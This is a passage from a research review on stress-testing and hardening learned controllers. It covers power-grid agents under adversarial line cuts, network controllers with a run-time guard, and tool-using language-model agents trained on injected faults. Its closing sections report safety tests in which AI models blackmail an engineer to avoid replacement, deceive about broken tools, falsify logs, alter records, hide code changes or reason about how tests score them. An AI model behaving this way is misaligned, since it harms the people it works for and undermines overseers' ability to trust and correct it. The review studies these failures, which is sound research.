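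The scores may also understate the damage done by attacks. A score of zero is the result of doing nothing in the same scenario, and attacks presumably make that result worse too. An agent could then survive for less time under attack and still get the same score.

Omnes and colleagues also tested whether the agents kept the grid ready for a failure. In runs without an opponent, they simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step and recorded whether anything overloaded. Baidu's robustness entry was clearly the best prepared. The Huawei and State Grid agents did about as well as the simple program that only reconnects lines, so they probably relied on reacting after an attack. The measure is harsh because it puts 95% of the weight on the worst fifth of the lines. By my calculation, the most dangerous line alone gets about 78%, so an agent that secured nine of the ten lines would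 score only about 22% of the maximum.

Even the winning agent performed inconsistently. In one December week, it survived an attack on a major line by taking 20 actions in four hours, some of them in combinations too complex for human operators to work out. It then failed under a later attack that Marot and colleagues think a person could probably have handled.

### One agent, four kinds of training

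Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, made a comparison that was not possible in the competition. They took the KAIST agent that had won the earlier 2020 competition and trained it for 100 rounds without attacks. They then trained copies of it for another 100 rounds against different attackers. One attacker cut lines at random, another favoured heavily loaded lines, and the third was a neural network that had learned which cuts hurt the agent most.

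Each attacker could strike every 50 steps, or about every four hours. The table shows the average number of steps the agent survived in three-day scenarios of 864 steps.

| Attacker in training | No attacks | Random attacks | Attacks on loaded lines | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Favours loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
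| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker helped in every test, including those with the two attackers that the agent had not trained against. Without attacks, the agent's score rose from 41.2 to 56.3, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0. An agent that trained against random attacks for the same number of rounds scored only 42.2, so extra training time doesn't explain the gain.

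Training on random attacks gave narrower protection. The agent trained this way survived longer under random attacks and attacks on loaded lines, but it lasted only 24 steps under learned attacks, fewer than the agent that had never trained with an attacker. Testing with only random attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

The hardened agent still blacked out after an average of one to one and a half days of attacks. The test also seems to have used the same learned attacker as training. Pan and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the improved agent, though a new one might have found new weaknesses. They also excluded every line whose loss caused an immediate blackout, so both training and testing left out the worst single failures.

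Pan and colleagues also attacked Baidu's winning agent from the robustness track. It survived all 864 steps without attacks, but only 155 when an attacker that favoured loaded lines struck every four hours instead of once a day. The agent's competition score therefore depended on the daily schedule, but this doesn't prove that the agent had overfitted, because more frequent attacks are harder for any agent.

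### Why ordinary performance did not suffer

Enriched training made some driving agents slower or worse at easy scenarios, but neither grid study found such an effect. One likely reason is that ordinary operation also includes overloads and lines out for maintenance, so practice with missing lines is useful even when nobody attacks. The grid agent can also see which lines are out, so it doesn't face the uncertainty of a driving agent on a road that may be icy.

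An agent trained to expect an attack every day may keep more spare capacity than a grid with rare failures needs, which means running expensive power stations. The competition's scores would barely reflect this extra cost, because 80 of the 100 points were for survival and no team earned any of the other 20. Pan and colleagues interpret their agent's higher score as a saving in energy costs, but the score also rises when the agent avoids blackouts. A separate figure for the cost of completed episodes would show whether the agent saved energy costs.

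### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Results after 2020 were hard to compare because entrants used different inputs, actions and data. RL2Grid, which Marchesini and colleagues developed with grid operators, standardises these for 39 tasks and extends each episode to a month. With up to 48 hours of training, the best standard learning method kept a grid of 14 substations running for 99% of the month. On the larger grids tested, no method kept the grid running for more than 29% of the month, or about nine days.

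Attacks don't seem to be the main obstacle. On a grid of 118 substations, the best result was 28% with an opponent and 19% without one, though the two versions also differ in other ways, such as batteries. These are averages from the end of training. Marchesini and colleagues did not test whether training with the opponent helps. They consider random opponents inadequate and recommend testing every single failure or using attackers tailored to the agent. Pan and colleagues' results support that recommendation. A follow-up, *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), divides control of the grid among several agents.

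*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) combined a neural network with a search through possible future actions. On the 14-substation grid, this agent survived 98.4% of a four-week horizon, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. But *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the standard versions of this grid as having no opponent, so the result provides no evidence about unexpected line failures.

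The 2026 L2RPN challenge included attacks on 22 lines in three regions. Its rules cancel an attack if any attackable line in the region is already out of service. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that exploits this rule by keeping one such line disconnected in each region. In 764 local test scenarios, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706.

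A storm can hit a region where a line is already out, so those 27 extra completions are not evidence of safety on a real grid. Disconnecting the lines also removed some of the grid's spare capacity, and 33 scenarios were completed only without the trick. The same rule makes sensible repairs counterproductive. A program that only reconnected lines suffered 3,513 attacks and completed 92 scenarios, while doing nothing led to 1,226 attacks and 152 completions.

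Krame Kadurha and colleagues report the trick and measure its effect separately, so readers can discount it. Their controller completed 679 scenarios without it, so the trick doesn't explain most of its success. The controller chooses actions using optimisation and short simulations rather than a trained policy, and the learned components they tried brought no detectable benefit. Training against attacks may still be the best way to improve a learned agent, but a controller can do well in this challenge without being learned.

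### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

All these opponents attack by disconnecting a line. The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had different causes. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, a 49-member expert panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and rapid disconnections of generators in Spain. No learned controller is known to have caused the blackout, and the panel's summary of causes names none. But the blackout shows that a set of crisis scenarios limited to line disconnections can leave out other ways a grid fails.

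Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Generators can help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If the voltage rises too far, a generator disconnects to protect itself, which may let the voltage rise further and disconnect the next one. In Spain, voltage fluctuations and oscillations were followed by widespread generator shutdowns and then a cascade of shutdowns from overvoltage, according to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

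| | L2RPN and RL2Grid | Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disturbance | Maintenance or an opponent removes a line | Voltage fluctuations, oscillations and loss of generation |
| How the failure spreads | Overloaded lines disconnect | Generators disconnect because of high voltage |
| Time scale | Steps of five minutes | About 90 seconds |
| Relevant controls | Rerouting power and changing production | Control of voltage and reactive power |

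Grid2Op, as these benchmarks use it, cannot reproduce the Iberian cascade. Its equations give voltages only for a steady state, which excludes oscillations that develop over seconds. The published rules disconnect lines that carry too much current but have no equivalent for generators exposed to high voltage. The whole cascade would also fit within a third of one time step, before the agent could act.

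The agents also lack the relevant controls. After the 2020 competition, Marot and colleagues judged that two of the weeks no agent survived were nearly impossible without new options such as voltage control or deliberately cutting off some consumers. RL2Grid's safety constraints cover overloaded lines, unmet demand and parts of the grid that become isolated, but not voltage limits, and its standard observations don't include voltage magnitude.

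Zetto and colleagues cite the Iberian blackout as a reason to develop agents that relieve overloaded lines. The panel describes that blackout as an overvoltage cascade, though overloads can also cause blackouts. In their tests, agents that received only the line loads learned faster and more steadily than agents that received all the data, including voltages. Leaving out voltages is sensible for this benchmark, where they seldom affect the outcome, but on a real grid the agent would miss the warning signs of an overvoltage cascade.

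In its press briefing, ENTSO-E (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind on the European system, so a developer who added past European blackouts to the training data would have had no overvoltage case to include. An adversarial search in Grid2Op would not have found one either, however many lines it cut.

Adding this scenario class would therefore require a simulator with time steps of seconds or less and generators that disconnect at high voltage. The agent would need voltage readings and a way to act on them. Grid2Op can work with other power-flow simulators, including industrial ones, which might provide some of this. A different opponent would also be needed, because the current one removes one line at a time and the Iberian blackout had several causes at once.

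## Network controllers: retraining on worst cases or guarding at run time

Power-grid agents trained against attacks also performed well without them. In a May 2026 comparison, however, retraining computer-network controllers on damaging conditions usually reduced the damage but made all of them worse in ordinary conditions. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) propose ReGuard, which leaves the controller unchanged and adds rules that correct its decisions in risky situations.

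### Three controllers and their traces

The study covers three controllers trained by reinforcement learning:

- Sage decides how fast a computer sends data. Sending too slowly wastes the connection, while sending too fast fills the queues along the route, which delays packets and eventually loses them.
- Pensieve chooses the quality of the next chunk of a streamed video, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). If the chunk arrives after the stored video has run out, the picture freezes.
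- Park assigns each incoming job to one of ten servers, some much faster than others.

A network trace is a record of how conditions changed over time, such as the bandwidth of a phone connection during a commute. A simulator can replay the trace while the controller acts. This is a closed-loop test because the controller's actions affect the queues and the amount of buffered video, even though the bandwidth follows the recording. In Park, a trace lists when jobs arrive and how large they are.

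The ordinary conditions, which Hè and colleagues call normal, came from earlier research. The conditions for Sage included internet routes between 16 US cities, routes to 13 servers abroad and 23 mobile traces from New York. Pensieve had 375 US broadband traces and 425 Norwegian mobile traces. Park had 200 traces of five kinds, half for training and half for testing.

### Genet's curriculum

Genet is the main retraining method in the comparison. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found in *GENET* that learned controllers often beat traditional rules on average but lost to them in a substantial share of test conditions. The problem got worse as training covered a wider range of networks. Each update typically uses only 20 to 50 randomly chosen environments, so successive updates can push the policy in different directions.

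A controller may learn as little from a nearly dead connection as a driving agent learns from an unavoidable crash. Genet therefore looks for environments where a traditional rule scores much better than the learned controller, because a better result is then known to be possible. It chooses which network settings to try next with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the score gaps measured so far. Genet adds the settings with large gaps to training and repeats the search as the controller improves.

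Training with Genet improved performance over ordinary training by 8–25% in video streaming, 14–24% in congestion control (the sending-rate task) and 15% in load balancing. But Xia and colleagues warn that Genet doesn't guarantee robustness against adversarial conditions. It also depends on the chosen rule, because it skips environments where the rule does badly, even when the controller could still improve there.

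### How ReGuard finds avoidable losses

ReGuard compares the controller with several alternatives and uses the best one in each scenario. The performance lost in scenario e, known as regret, is

R(e) = J(best alternative, e) − J(controller, e)

where J is the total score. Suppose a controller scores 10 on a terrible connection where the best alternative scores 12, and 40 on a better connection where the best alternative scores 90. The regret is 2 in the first case and 50 in the second, so ReGuard prefers the second, even though the controller scored higher there.

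The search agent is also a reinforcement learner. At each step it sets the next network condition, and its reward is the resulting regret. For Sage, it controls bandwidth and can also control delay and packet loss. Sage and three conventional methods, BBR, Cubic and NewReno, each run on a separate copy of the same emulated connection, so they face identical changes without affecting one another. For Park, the alternatives are three simple rules, such as choosing the server that would finish the job soonest.

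The alternative that Pensieve is compared with tries every sequence of quality levels over the next few chunks, using the bandwidth that the search has actually chosen. No real controller could know that bandwidth in advance, so some of Pensieve's regret comes from lacking this information.

Hè and colleagues describe the result as a certified lower bound on the worst-case loss. Any scenario with a measured regret of 50 does prove that the worst case is at least 50. Their theorem also says how far short of the worst case the search can fall:

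R(found) ≥ R(worst) − ε − δ

Here ε is the error of the search and δ is the error from using an imperfect alternative. The theorem doesn't show that either error is small, so the search could still have missed a much worse scenario. Unlike adaptive stress testing for aircraft, the search also doesn't favor probable conditions, though an operator can limit which conditions it tries.

### When the guard steps in

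A bad result over a whole run doesn't show which decisions caused it. ReGuard therefore compares the controller's actions with those of the best alternative and labels each recorded situation "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". It uses "abstain" when the regret is small or the right correction is unclear.

A rule learner then turns the labels into short conditions based on what the controller can observe. One rule for Pensieve limits the bitrate to 750 kbps when little video is buffered, several measurements of recent bandwidth are in the lowest 10% of normal values, recent delays are in the worst 5%, and the next chunk is large. If no rule applies, the guard leaves the controller's action unchanged. When a rule does apply, the guard slightly changes the sending rate for Sage. For Pensieve and Park, it rules out some choices and picks the remaining one that the controller ranks highest.

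The rules also help to explain the failures. In one test, Sage's connection dropped from 150 to 5 megabits per second (Mbps), and Sage cut the amount of data it allowed in transit from 261 packets to 11. It took 9.15 seconds to get back to half the earlier amount, compared with 0.05 seconds for BBR. In the discovered scenarios, Park sent 76.3% of jobs to one slow server, up from 5.6% in normal conditions, even though at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time.

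### The comparison

Hè and colleagues compared the guard with two kinds of retraining. The first was fine-tuning, in which they continued training the controller on scenarios found by either a single search method or five methods together. The second was Genet, which they ran for 20 rounds, twice as many as in the original work.

The table shows the remaining performance gap, adjusted for the scale of each scenario, so lower is better. "Found" means scenarios from ReGuard's own search. The guard's results are from its first round.

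| Method | Pensieve, normal | Pensieve, found | Sage, normal | Sage, found | Park, normal | Park, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 0.565 | 633 | 0.009 | 0.288 | 0.0029 | 0.335 |
| Fine-tuned, one method | 0.590 | 555 | 0.078 | 0.201 | 0.0031 | 0.177 |
| Fine-tuned, five methods | 0.604 | 580 | 0.136 | 0.141 | 0.0041 | 0.135 |
| Genet | 0.702 | 1,329 | 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.0052 | 0.287 |
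| ReGuard | 0.459 | 95 | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.0023 | 0.070 |

In the discovered scenarios, the guard removed 85% of the gap for Pensieve, 80% for Sage and 79% for Park. It also did slightly better than the original controllers on normal traces. Another version of the Park results puts the remaining gap in the discovered scenarios at 0.091, a reduction of 73%, which is still the best result for those scenarios.

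Every form of retraining increased the gap on normal traces, and Genet increased it most. Sage's gap grew to about 16 times its original size after retraining with Genet and 15 times after fine-tuning on all five methods' scenarios. With Genet, Pensieve's gap grew by 24% and Park's by 81%, but Park's original gap was so small that this added only about 0.2 percentage points.

Pensieve's huge numbers in the discovered scenarios come partly from the scoring. A chunk at the highest quality adds 4.3 points, and each second of frozen picture subtracts 4.3. At one moment in the tests, Pensieve requested the highest quality over a connection of 1 kbps. Each second of that video would take 4,300 seconds to arrive, more than an hour, compared with five minutes at the lowest quality. A viewer would have given up in either case, but the difference counts as an enormous avoidable loss in the score. A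 few such moments can dominate the average, so the 85% reduction may matter much less to viewers than its size suggests.

### Whether retraining had a fair chance

The retrained controllers were at a disadvantage because the five sets used for fine-tuning all came from searches or random variation of the network settings, and none consisted of normal traces. If a controller no longer trains on ordinary conditions, some loss of performance under them is unsurprising. Waymo's gradual schedule, which kept some easy driving, had much less of this problem.

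Sage was also at a disadvantage because it learns offline, from recordings, and Hè and colleagues fine-tuned it only on recordings of its own runs in the discovered scenarios. If Sage always recovers slowly from a drop in bandwidth, those recordings contain few examples of a fast recovery. The guard learned from BBR and the other alternatives, which recovered quickly. A fairer test would have trained Sage on the alternatives' actions as well, mixed with normal traces.

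The study also doesn't report the number of fine-tuning steps or the amount of data, so the controllers may have trained too little to learn the new conditions or so long that they forgot the old ones. It doesn't clearly separate the effect of the hard scenarios from the effect of any further training. Further training lowered the performance of finished robot policies even when the extra scenarios were random.

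Genet's poor result also calls for caution. Xia and colleagues designed Genet to choose environments during training and improve average performance, and in their tests it did so for Pensieve and Park. Hè and colleagues instead used it to repair finished controllers in their worst cases. They acknowledge that Genet has a different goal, so its failure in their tests doesn't contradict the earlier gains. The comparison is good evidence against retraining a finished controller on crises alone, but weak evidence against enrichment that keeps ordinary scenarios in the mix.

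### Scenarios from other searches

The rules came from training scenarios, and the tests used separate ones. But in the main comparison, the same search produced both sets, which is the weakness of a matched update. Hè and colleagues therefore also tested the guard on scenarios from Genet, random variation, an adversarial search by Gilad and colleagues, and Indago, which predicts failures from earlier training runs. ReGuard's rules had used none of these scenarios, whereas the controllers fine-tuned on scenarios from all five methods had trained on similar ones.

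For Sage, the guard generalised well. It removed 63% of the gap in Indago's scenarios and at least 90% in the other three sets, and it beat every retrained version in all four. For Pensieve, the guard removed 75% of the gap in random scenarios but only 22% in Indago's, 15% in those of Gilad and colleagues, and 3% in Genet's. The controller retrained with Genet removed 61% of the gap in Genet's scenarios, so retraining helped on the kind of scenario it used, but the controller got worse elsewhere.

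Park's result is less certain. In the scenarios of Gilad and colleagues, the guard removed 68% of the gap, while fine-tuning on all five methods' scenarios removed 64%. The other version of the Park results gives the guard only 47%, which would be worse than fine-tuning. The claim that the guard generalises better than retraining is therefore well supported for Sage but not for all three controllers.

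ReGuard can also search again with the guard in place and relearn the rules from all the scenarios found so far. After three rounds, the average loss the search could find fell from 63.8% to 3.8% of achievable performance for Sage, and from 33.5% to 2.4% for Park. But the same kind of search produced both the training and the test scenarios, so testing the final version with a different search would be more convincing.

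### A correction without a guarantee

Like the gate for robots, the guard leaves most decisions to the original policy. It also adds little computing time. Sage must make a decision every 10 milliseconds, and each decision took about half of that time with the guard and 41% of it without.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter kind of guard called a shield. A shield uses a model of the world to block unsafe actions and can provide formal safety guarantees, but it is harder to apply to large systems. ReGuard needs no such model, so it is practical for a system as complicated as Sage, but its corrections are not guaranteed to be safe.

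For Sage, a bad correction could also harm other users. The score gives 60% of its weight to the delivery rate, 25% to delay and 15% to packet loss, but does not measure whether connections share capacity fairly. In the second after the drop to 5 Mbps, BBR allowed an average of 1,097 packets in transit, compared with Sage's 19. At 5 Mbps, BBR's 1,097 packets would take about two and a half seconds to get through, so a video call on the same link could suffer badly. Before using a rule that makes Sage send more data, an operator would have to test it with other traffic on the same link.

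## Language-model agents trained on injected tool failures

A language model can act as a controller if a program lets it use tools, such as an order lookup or a command that issues refunds. At each step, the model reads the conversation and the tool results so far, then writes a message or a tool call. The program runs any tool call and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. The model counts as a learned controller because training produced the policy that makes these choices.

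For a language-model agent, a crisis can begin when a tool times out, returns wrong data or is unavailable. The fault may be harmless by itself but becomes serious if the agent carries on as usual, for example by inventing a delivery date it couldn't look up or basing a refund on an outdated record. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) injected such faults into tests of tool-using agents and trained two models to recover from them.

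### Retry, switch or hand over

Each tool call has a 60% chance of working. Otherwise, one of nine faults occurs. Six of them produce a visible error, such as a timeout or a refused login, and the call doesn't run. With the other three, the call runs and shows no error, but the answer has missing fields, an old status or numbers 10–25% off. A run can include up to five random faults. At these rates, an agent that makes ten calls has a 99% chance of at least one fault, so this is a severe stress test rather than an estimate of how often real tools fail.

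Random faults alone are a poor test of judgement. If a timeout happens to clear on the second call, an agent that always retries looks robust. If it persists, an agent that made a sensible choice may still fail. Chen and colleagues therefore decide in advance which response can work. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a lamp and the agent needs the product's details:

- In a retry scenario, the usual lookup still works, apart from random faults.
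- In a switch scenario, the usual lookup stays blocked for the whole conversation, but another tool, such as a search by product name, can supply the details.
- In an impossible scenario, every tool that could supply the details stays blocked, and the agent should hand the customer over to a person.

Without special training, all seven models tested were sensitive to faults. Across ten task sets, faults lowered the success rate in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. GLM-4.7, one of the stronger models, fell from 77.5% to 38.5% on a function-calling test, which requires a model to call the right software functions in the right order.

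### Five phases of training

The main model was Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and the researchers repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B. They had 1,339 retail customer-service tasks, of which they used 937 for reinforcement learning and kept 402 for testing. The curriculum introduced the harder scenarios gradually:

| Phase | Retry | Switch | Impossible | Random faults allowed per run |
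|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2 |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 5 |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 5 | 30% | 45% | 25% | 5 |

The agent moved to the next phase when it passed set thresholds. For instance, it could leave phases 2 and 3 only when its switching rate and success rate both exceeded 25%. It attempted each task 16 times, eight with faults and eight under ordinary conditions. The network controllers in the ReGuard comparison had no practice under ordinary conditions during fine-tuning.

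An untrained model recovers from tool failures so rarely that reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore added a block of text, called Bayesian Tool Memory, to the prompt during training. It lists how often earlier runs succeeded after each fault in each tool, which tools can replace one another, and rules such as retrying at least once before trying anything else. They also tested the trained agent without this memory.

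A completed task earns 1 point, minus 0.02 for each turn after the twelfth. An uncompleted task earns up to 0.3 for the required actions the agent got right. Handing over an impossible task therefore earns nothing extra, even though it is the correct response. The researchers left out a reward for stopping because it might teach the agent to give up too early. Handovers rose from 23.7% to 33.3% of runs once training included impossible tasks, but the increase doesn't show whether the agent handed over the right tasks. The final tests don't show this either, because they score only tasks the agent can complete.

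### Results with and without faults

The three test modes are no faults, faults with the 16 standard tools, and faults with five alternative tools added to those 16. The table shows the percentage of the 402 test tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, memory only | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
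| Qwen3-4B, trained | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, with memory | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 58.3 | 33.3 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, memory only | 57.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 56.8 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, with memory | 59.4 | 41.4 | 44.6 |

Training did not clearly reduce performance on tasks without faults. The trained 4B agent with memory had a completion rate 0.4 percentage points lower than the original agent's, which is within the variation between test runs. The trained 8B agent lost 1.5 points without memory, or about six tasks, but gained 1.1 points with memory. The trained 4B agent with memory used about 19% more tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) on these tasks, though most of that increase also appeared with memory but no training.

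When faults were injected, the memory helped the 4B model more than training did. It added 16.8 points with the standard tools, compared with 6.3 for training. Training an agent that already had the memory added only 3.9 points with the standard tools and 1.9 with the alternatives, and the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance. As with the guard for network controllers, a developer could get most of the benefit without changing the policy. Each model had only one training run, so another run might give a different result.

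After each test task, the researchers updated the memory's recovery rates according to whether the benchmark had marked the task as completed. A real customer-service agent may never receive such a mark. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, which includes the training tasks, a frozen version of the memory raised the 4B model's success rate from 23.2% to 37.8%, and the updated version raised it to 41.6%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the marks given during testing.

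Ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning, both without the memory, changed the same model's score with the standard tools by no more than one point. Chen and colleagues' full method reached 45.9%, but only that agent had the memory during the test. The 6.3-point gain on the 402 test tasks is the fairer measure of their training, though it doesn't show how much the curriculum contributed.

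The gain also depends on how often tools fail. When 5% of calls had a fault instead of 40%, the original 4B agent completed 53.2% of tasks and the trained agent with memory completed 62.2%. This 9-point gain is probably a better guide to performance in real use than the 20.7-point gain in the stress test, although Chen and colleagues simulated all the faults rather than taking them from real incidents.

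In the simulator, a call that returns a visible error never takes effect. This simplification makes retrying look safer than it is. A real payment request can time out after the payment has gone through, so an agent that has learned to retry could charge a customer twice.

### From retail to other tasks

Chen and colleagues then tested the retail-trained 4B agent on airline bookings, telecom support and function calling, using faults and the standard tools. In these tests, the memory contained information about each new domain's tools.

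| Test | Tasks | Original | Trained on retail | Memory only | Trained, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 584 | 30.7% | 33.4% | 36.6% | 39.7% |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Function calling | 200 | 13.5% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 18.5% |

With training alone, the agent completed about 16 more airline tasks, one more telecom task and three more function-calling tasks, but chance could explain any of these gains. The original agent completed only about a fifth of the telecom tasks even without faults, so practice at recovering from faults could hardly help there.

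*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of held-out test for the same underlying failure: those with new scenarios, a new domain or a new task format. The retail test uses new scenarios and the airline test uses a new domain, but both keep the nine faults from training. A held-out fault could be a tool that sends the same answer to every query. Without a test on such a fault, the gain could partly be benchmark overfitting of the kind that Fail2Drive tested for in driving models.

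### Adding successes instead of crises

Chen and colleagues injected far more faults than an agent would meet in service, and their reward doesn't weight those faults down to match a realistic rate. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) study the effect of such a correction in language-model training, but their enrichment adds hinted successes instead of crises. When a model almost never solves a problem, it gets no reward to learn from, so a copy of the model sees part of the solution and produces more correct answers for training. These hints change the answers a model gives, not the situations it faces. The memory in Chen and colleagues' training works somewhat like a hint, because it makes successful recoveries more common.

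Let π(x) be the probability that the model produces answer x without a hint, and q(x) the probability with one. If training uses the hinted answers without correction, the model learns as if the reward R(x) were

R′(x) = [q(x)/π(x)] · R(x)

Kim and Barke give an example with two correct answers, each worth 1 point. The hint raises the probability of the first from 1% to 10% and lowers that of the second from 4% to 2%. The total probability of a correct answer rises from 5% to 12%, but the effective rewards become 10 and 0.5, so the model learns to prefer the first answer. Multiplying each contribution by π(x)/q(x), the answer's probability without the hint divided by its probability with it, makes both rewards 1 again. This is the same kind of weight as p/q for scenarios.

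This distortion helps if the hint favours good answers that the model would rarely find by itself, but it can also do harm. In a small simulation where the hint favoured answers worth half a point, uncorrected training got stuck on those answers, while training with the exact original gradient went on to find answers worth a full point.

The distortion can also weaken the penalty that many developers subtract from the reward when the model drifts too far from its original behaviour. If hints make every success ten times as common, the penalty has a tenth of its intended strength relative to the reward. In another simulation, the score on the distorted objective kept rising while the score on the original objective peaked at about step 70 and then fell. A developer who monitored only the enriched samples could miss the decline.

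Correction can produce extreme weights for long answers, because an answer's weight is the product of the weights of all its tokens. If each token had a weight of 1.1, a 200-token answer would have a weight of about 190 million and would far outweigh the rest of the batch. Kim and Barke reduce this problem by generating a batch of answers in parallel. When the weights become too uneven, they copy partial answers with large weights, drop many of those with small ones, and make the weights equal again.

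### What the correction changed

Kim and Barke tested this on Qwen3-1.7B with 500 mathematics problems that the model initially solved in only about 2% of attempts. They compared training without hints, with uncorrected hints and with corrected hints, and scored all three versions on 300 other problems. Both hinted versions lagged behind the unhinted one until about step 250 of 500 and then outperformed it, so stopping at step 200 would have made the hints look harmful.

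The proposed explanation is that unhinted training quickly reinforced the few kinds of problem the model could already solve. The model's single-attempt score rose at first, but by the end of training it was less likely than the untrained model to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. The hinted versions learned from a wider range of successes and became more likely to do so.

The correction kept this wider range but may have slowed the gains, because it gives little weight to answers that the model would rarely produce without a hint. The corrected version's final lead over unhinted training was not statistically significant on single attempts (95% interval −0.21 to 1.12 percentage points), but it was significant when the model had several attempts. The correction was also only approximate, because the training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same problem,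 which introduces another bias.

The lesson for crisis training is to measure progress on unenriched cases and to train for long enough. The experiment can't show whether weighting tool faults by their real frequency would improve an agent.

### Training on scenarios like the safety test

Laboratories also train on artificial scenarios that resemble their safety tests. Anthropic's tests put its Claude models in fictional situations where they can reach a goal by doing something harmful. In one, an agent reading a company's email learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) added several kinds of data to Claude Sonnet 4's training and measured how often it acted harmfully in three such tests.

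| Added training data | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

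Training on scenarios similar to the tests improved behaviour on those tests, but not on Anthropic's held-out automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The advice data looked quite different from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools. Training on it still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and produced the best overall score on an older version of the audit.

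Adding dissimilar data barely reduced the rate of harmful actions, to 19%, when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely. The quality of the answers therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of scenarios.

The released models fit the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

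Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score could partly reflect training on similar scenarios. Anthropic did not train later models on such scenarios, but it used the test to choose among training methods, and the models' training text may include published descriptions of the test. In a later study with new simulated workplaces, Anthropic found other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

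Kutasov and colleagues also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI. This kind of training may be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that document-based training carried over inconsistently to behaviour the researchers couldn't demonstrate directly, and that later training on a little conflicting data could override it. Those experiments used other models and mostly a single, fairly simple setting.

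### Broken tools and user files at OpenAI

According to the 2025 system card for GPT-5, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return errors during training, removed images that users had asked about, and set coding tasks that the model couldn't complete. It rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task, the kind of reward that Chen and colleagues left out.

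On tests with the same kinds of obstacle, the reasoning version of GPT-5 was deceptive much less often than its predecessor, o3. The deception rate fell from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, from 87% to 9% with missing images and from 47% to 17% on coding tasks. On AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether a model declines questions it can't answer, GPT-5 correctly declined 53% of such questions, compared with 44% for o3. In conversations representative of real use, an automated monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's.

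Behaviour also improved outside the matching tests, but OpenAI compared two different models rather than the same model with and without the new scenarios, so some of the improvement may come from other changes.

*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, reports that GPT-5 had a deception rate of 3.4% on a test involving falsified logs, rising to 21% when the instructions told it to pursue its goal above all else. GPT-5 also reasoned about how the test would score it in 48% of samples, so its behaviour in tests may not match its behaviour in use. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added to its deception tests two behaviours it had found in an earlier model, including using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources.

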